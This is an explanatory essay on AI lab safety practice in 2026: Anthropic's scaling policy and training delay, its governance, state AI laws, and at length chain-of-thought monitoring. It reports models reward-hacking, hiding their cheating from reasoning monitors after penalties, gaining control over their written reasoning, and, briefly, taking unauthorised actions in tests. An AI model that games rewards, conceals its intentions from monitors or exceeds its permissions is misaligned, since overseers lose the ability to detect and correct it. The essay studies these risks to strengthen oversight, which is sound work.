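Five days later, in the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI research. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen so far. The original policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, but version 3.4 mainly requires more reporting. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must have outsiders review the full text.

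On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

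Anthropic had already shifted about 150 product engineers to security work from April, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security and monitoring in recent months, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 others were to follow from the teams that build its models. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

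This six-week delay is the clearest change of pace at Anthropic, and unlike the Mythos restriction, it affected the development of the next model. It is also in tension with what Anthropic had been saying about acting alone. In June the company argued that a pause by one lab would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A lab also couldn't easily check that its rivals had stopped, because "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz (2026) quotes the company. Six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause, so the delay doesn't contradict that argument, but it does show that a lab can slow down somewhat on its own and still compete.

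Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another counted the transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety work as a further setback. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

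Outside pressure had also been building. By the start of September, Anthropic had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei's account and the critics' could both be right, since a company can act voluntarily while also responding to pressure.

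### Who can overrule management

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock. The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

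The trust therefore has no direct veto over an ordinary release. Instead, it can choose directors who could overrule or replace the chief executive. That power may be hard to use. OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and failed because nearly all the staff sided with him.

Shareholders have even less say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, and they can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

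This arrangement lets the founders delay a model even if investors want Anthropic to move faster and the share price falls. But Amodei is one of the founders, so their vote gives management more freedom rather than checking it. The trust is the only check in this structure that is independent of both the founders and the investors. Its power has no end date, although it can be amended.

### What the state laws require

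Three American states have begun to turn the labs' voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

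Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The duty to publish a framework clearly began as lab practice. Anthropic published its policy more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Independent audits have a partial precedent in METR's reviews and in the outside check Anthropic commissions about once a year on its compliance with its own procedures. The other duties draw less on lab practice. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to retaliate, but the law protected whistleblowers in other industries long before AI. Under its policy, Anthropic can also decide whether to tell the public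 about a serious breach, whereas state law now sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

None of these duties forces a company to hold back a model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than two months. It handles that law's requirements in separate documents and still describes its scaling policy as voluntary. Something similar happened in organic farming, where the law took over the parts an inspector could check. A regulator can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company should have paused.

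### A licence to race or a template for law

Critics argue that thresholds make continued racing look responsible. A company can cite its policy to carry on while its models are below the threshold, then rewrite the policy when a model reaches it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related argument that Anthropic gives other companies a reason to race by trying to lead the field so that they will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so getting others to copy them doesn't justify the added pressure to race.

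Amodei argues that responsible practices spread from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. According to MarketNews, Anthropic also claims that its scaling policy influenced SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the order of events is consistent with its claim, and legislators would have found it harder to require safety frameworks if no company had written one.

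The critics and Amodei may both be right, since the policy gave legislators a model and also gave Anthropic a respectable way to continue. The laws will do more to settle the argument than the policy can, and Anthropic is trying to shape them. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei said a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

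He also asked for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safeguards improve to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do on its own. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic's main reason for dropping that promise would no longer apply, at least to its American competitors.

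## Leaving a model's written reasoning untrained

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training dangerous models because stopping alone might have let competitors take the lead. Alignment researchers have also asked labs to make a smaller sacrifice and stop rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its chain of thought before it answers. Following this advice gives a lab nothing new to sell, so it tests whether safety research can get labs to give something up.

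### Why the reasoning is useful for oversight

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can't return to the lower ones. To build on those results further, the model has to write something down and read it back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

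In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) infer that a model has to write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. People can usually read this reasoning because the model learned to write from human text. Models also tend to write down reasoning when they don't need to, including remarks such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI had one model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. The paper reports that this can catch cheating far more effectively than checking only the model's actions. Reading the reasoning also helps researchers notice that a test is broken, or that a model has identified a task as a test. OpenAI believes that its monitors, had they been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency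 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

The written reasoning is still only partial evidence of the model's thinking. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, or do the incriminating part of its thinking without writing it down. Researchers can test for the first problem by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint clearly changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

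### What a penalty on the reasoning does

Suppose a model is learning to program and earns 1 point whenever its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, while a trick that fools the tests always works. When the lab sees the model writing about the trick in its reasoning, it can either deduct 0.8 points whenever a monitor finds such a plan there or fix the tests so that the trick fails. The table gives the average reward for each way of working.

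| What the model does | No change | Penalty on the reasoning | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Uses the trick and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Uses the trick without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the lab changes nothing, the model cheats but gets no extra reward for hiding it. Penalizing cheating that shows in the written reasoning makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, so it may help at first, when the model seldom cheats silently. But silent cheating still gets the highest reward, and once the model has happened to do it a few times, training will reinforce it, however large the penalty.

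In OpenAI's experiment, a little training against the monitor produced more capable and better-aligned agents. With more training, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing about their intentions. A lab that leaves the reasoning untrained therefore gives up a short-term improvement to keep a source of evidence.

Repairing the tests is safer than training the reasoning, though Korbak and colleagues warn that it could have a similar effect over many training runs. A lab that finds loopholes by reading its models' reasoning will repair those and miss the ones that never appear there.

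### What the 2025 position paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025. Its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations, and signed as individuals. Some, such as Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, had considerable influence over how their companies trained models. The two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later joined OpenAI and were two of the three safety staff it dismissed in October 2026.

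The paper uses "monitorability" for how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It asked frontier developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of monitorability;
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models;
- take the results into account when they decide how to train a model and whether to release it.

A lab might go back to an earlier version of a model if the model's reasoning became harder to monitor later in training. A lab considering a design that reasons without words might decide against it, or use it and explain why in the system card.

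The paper allowed for some training of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought that process supervision, which rewards individual steps, might make models much safer, and that a lab could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return. They made no recommendation about showing users the raw reasoning. Users might spot problems, but a company that published the reasoning would be tempted to train it to look respectable.

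They described several threats besides direct training. The reasoning may drift away from ordinary English under heavy reinforcement learning for correct answers. Training a model's final answers to please people may also affect its reasoning, because the same network writes both.

When the paper came out, labs were already training reasoning models mainly on their final results, without directly supervising the reasoning. So the researchers were largely asking labs to keep doing this even when the labs had a reason to stop.

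### Google's accidental penalty

Google later ran the experiment by mistake, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who looked only at this number would think the penalty had worked.

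But features that usually go with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The table applies both changes to a starting figure of 100 hacks, assuming the number of hacks rose in line with those features.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |
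| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Hacks the reasoning does not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 | +310% |

On this estimate, the hacks that a reader of the reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled. The hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only a tenth, so most of the 61 per cent must have some other explanation. Perhaps the model discussed its hacks more briefly or in different words.

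In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since models often find more loopholes as training goes on. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's experiment, and Google did not set out to produce it.

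### What the labs say they do, and what it costs them

OpenAI denies putting any direct pressure on the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The company has also done much of what the position paper recommended. It published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI's system cards have reported how much better a monitor performs when it can read the model's reasoning as well as watch its actions.

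Mowshowitz mentions in *Astra is hard to monitor* that Anthropic had an accident like Google's and trained on its models' reasoning. He suggests this may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did. Control here means the ability to reshape the reasoning on request and still do the task. Researchers want it to be low, because a model with little control would also find it hard to disguise its reasoning. Anthropic publishes scores for how often its models' reasoning is unfaithful, and these have been improving in its more powerful models.

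Google says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it describes the reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". It also found that Argon has no more control over what it writes than Gemini 3.1 Pro had, for reasoning of the same length. This is only limited reassurance because, according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control than any current model, and nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

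Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Davies and Bearman compared what the three companies disclose on five points, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether monitors catch harmful behaviour. At least one company reports on each point, but none reports on all five. The companies also use different tests and mostly run them privately. METR has read some models' raw reasoning under agreed terms, but most researchers see only summaries or no reasoning at all.

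Labs that leave the reasoning untrained give up a quick way to reduce cheating and perhaps some of the benefits of process supervision. They also forgo training models to reason more briefly, which could save money, or to write reasoning tidy enough to show customers. And they have to keep the reasoning out of the input to every program that assigns rewards, which two of the three companies have failed to do at least once.

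These drawbacks are modest, and leaving the reasoning untrained also helps labs build better products, because engineers who can read it find loopholes in their training and faults in their tests. This alignment tax is probably far smaller than that of OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

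Even a lab that never trains a model's written reasoning can lose it as evidence. If the model can solve a problem within its layers, it no longer has to write the steps down.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing improves as its perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

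perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6.

The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so a lab that wanted to stop this kind of loss would have to hold back the main process that makes its models more capable. That is a much larger sacrifice than leaving the reasoning out of the reward. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on every frontier lab to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

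Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. They caution that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability. Still, the combined results led them to expect that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

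OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* in March 2026. Just six months later, Astra could control 60.9 per cent of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human about half an hour, though it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems before. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes based on its general abilities.

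People disagree about why monitorability fell. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. Mowshowitz thinks the drop is too large for that explanation. He points out that monitorability fell most on tasks where a model might have a reason to conceal its thinking, and that the text models learn from now contains many discussions of how labs monitor them. Astra also reportedly uses a design called recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once before writing each token, which allows more reasoning between written tokens. OpenAI says this had little effect.

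Wang and colleagues' findings are consistent with both explanations, since they link unwritten reasoning to better pretraining and link control to reinforcement learning. If Korbak is right, the outlook is worse, because OpenAI has no mistake to correct.

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how oversight of AI might weaken. Their employer, the AI Security Institute, later reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

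### Whether the restraint would survive a higher price

OpenAI's own system card reported that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The company had to answer questions from the press and a US senator, but these did not stop the release. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

The release didn't break any promise in the position paper, which only asked labs to weigh monitorability along with everything else. OpenAI argued that a model's underlying alignment matters more than monitoring, and Korbak said that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions still worked reliably. But OpenAI also warned in the system card that if future generations showed similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki wrote more bluntly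 in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

The labs have adopted the less demanding requests. They leave the reasoning out of the reward, publish tests and admit to some of their accidents. No lab is known to have gone back to an earlier version of a model, rejected a more efficient architecture or held back a release because the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The restraint is a real change in how labs choose training methods, since they pass up one that improves agents in the short run. But it has held only while labs gave up little for it, and nothing so far suggests that a lab would accept a noticeably weaker model to keep its reasoning readable.

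Competition makes it harder to keep a model's reasoning monitorable when doing so requires sacrifices. Davies and Bearman think each company may hesitate to make them without some assurance that its rivals will too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. A duty to report would at least let each company know what the others are doing, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to keep the reasoning readable.

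Leaving the reasoning alone may also not be the best rule. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If reading it narrows four equally likely answers to two equally likely ones, the reasoning has supplied one bit. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for getting past one.

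The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and also helped with models they had left intact. It has an obvious gap, because a reader may be able to predict from the reasoning exactly what a model will do without learning why. A lab that used the method would be paying for extra training that customers would hardly notice, which would be a stronger sign of commitment than leaving the reasoning untrained.
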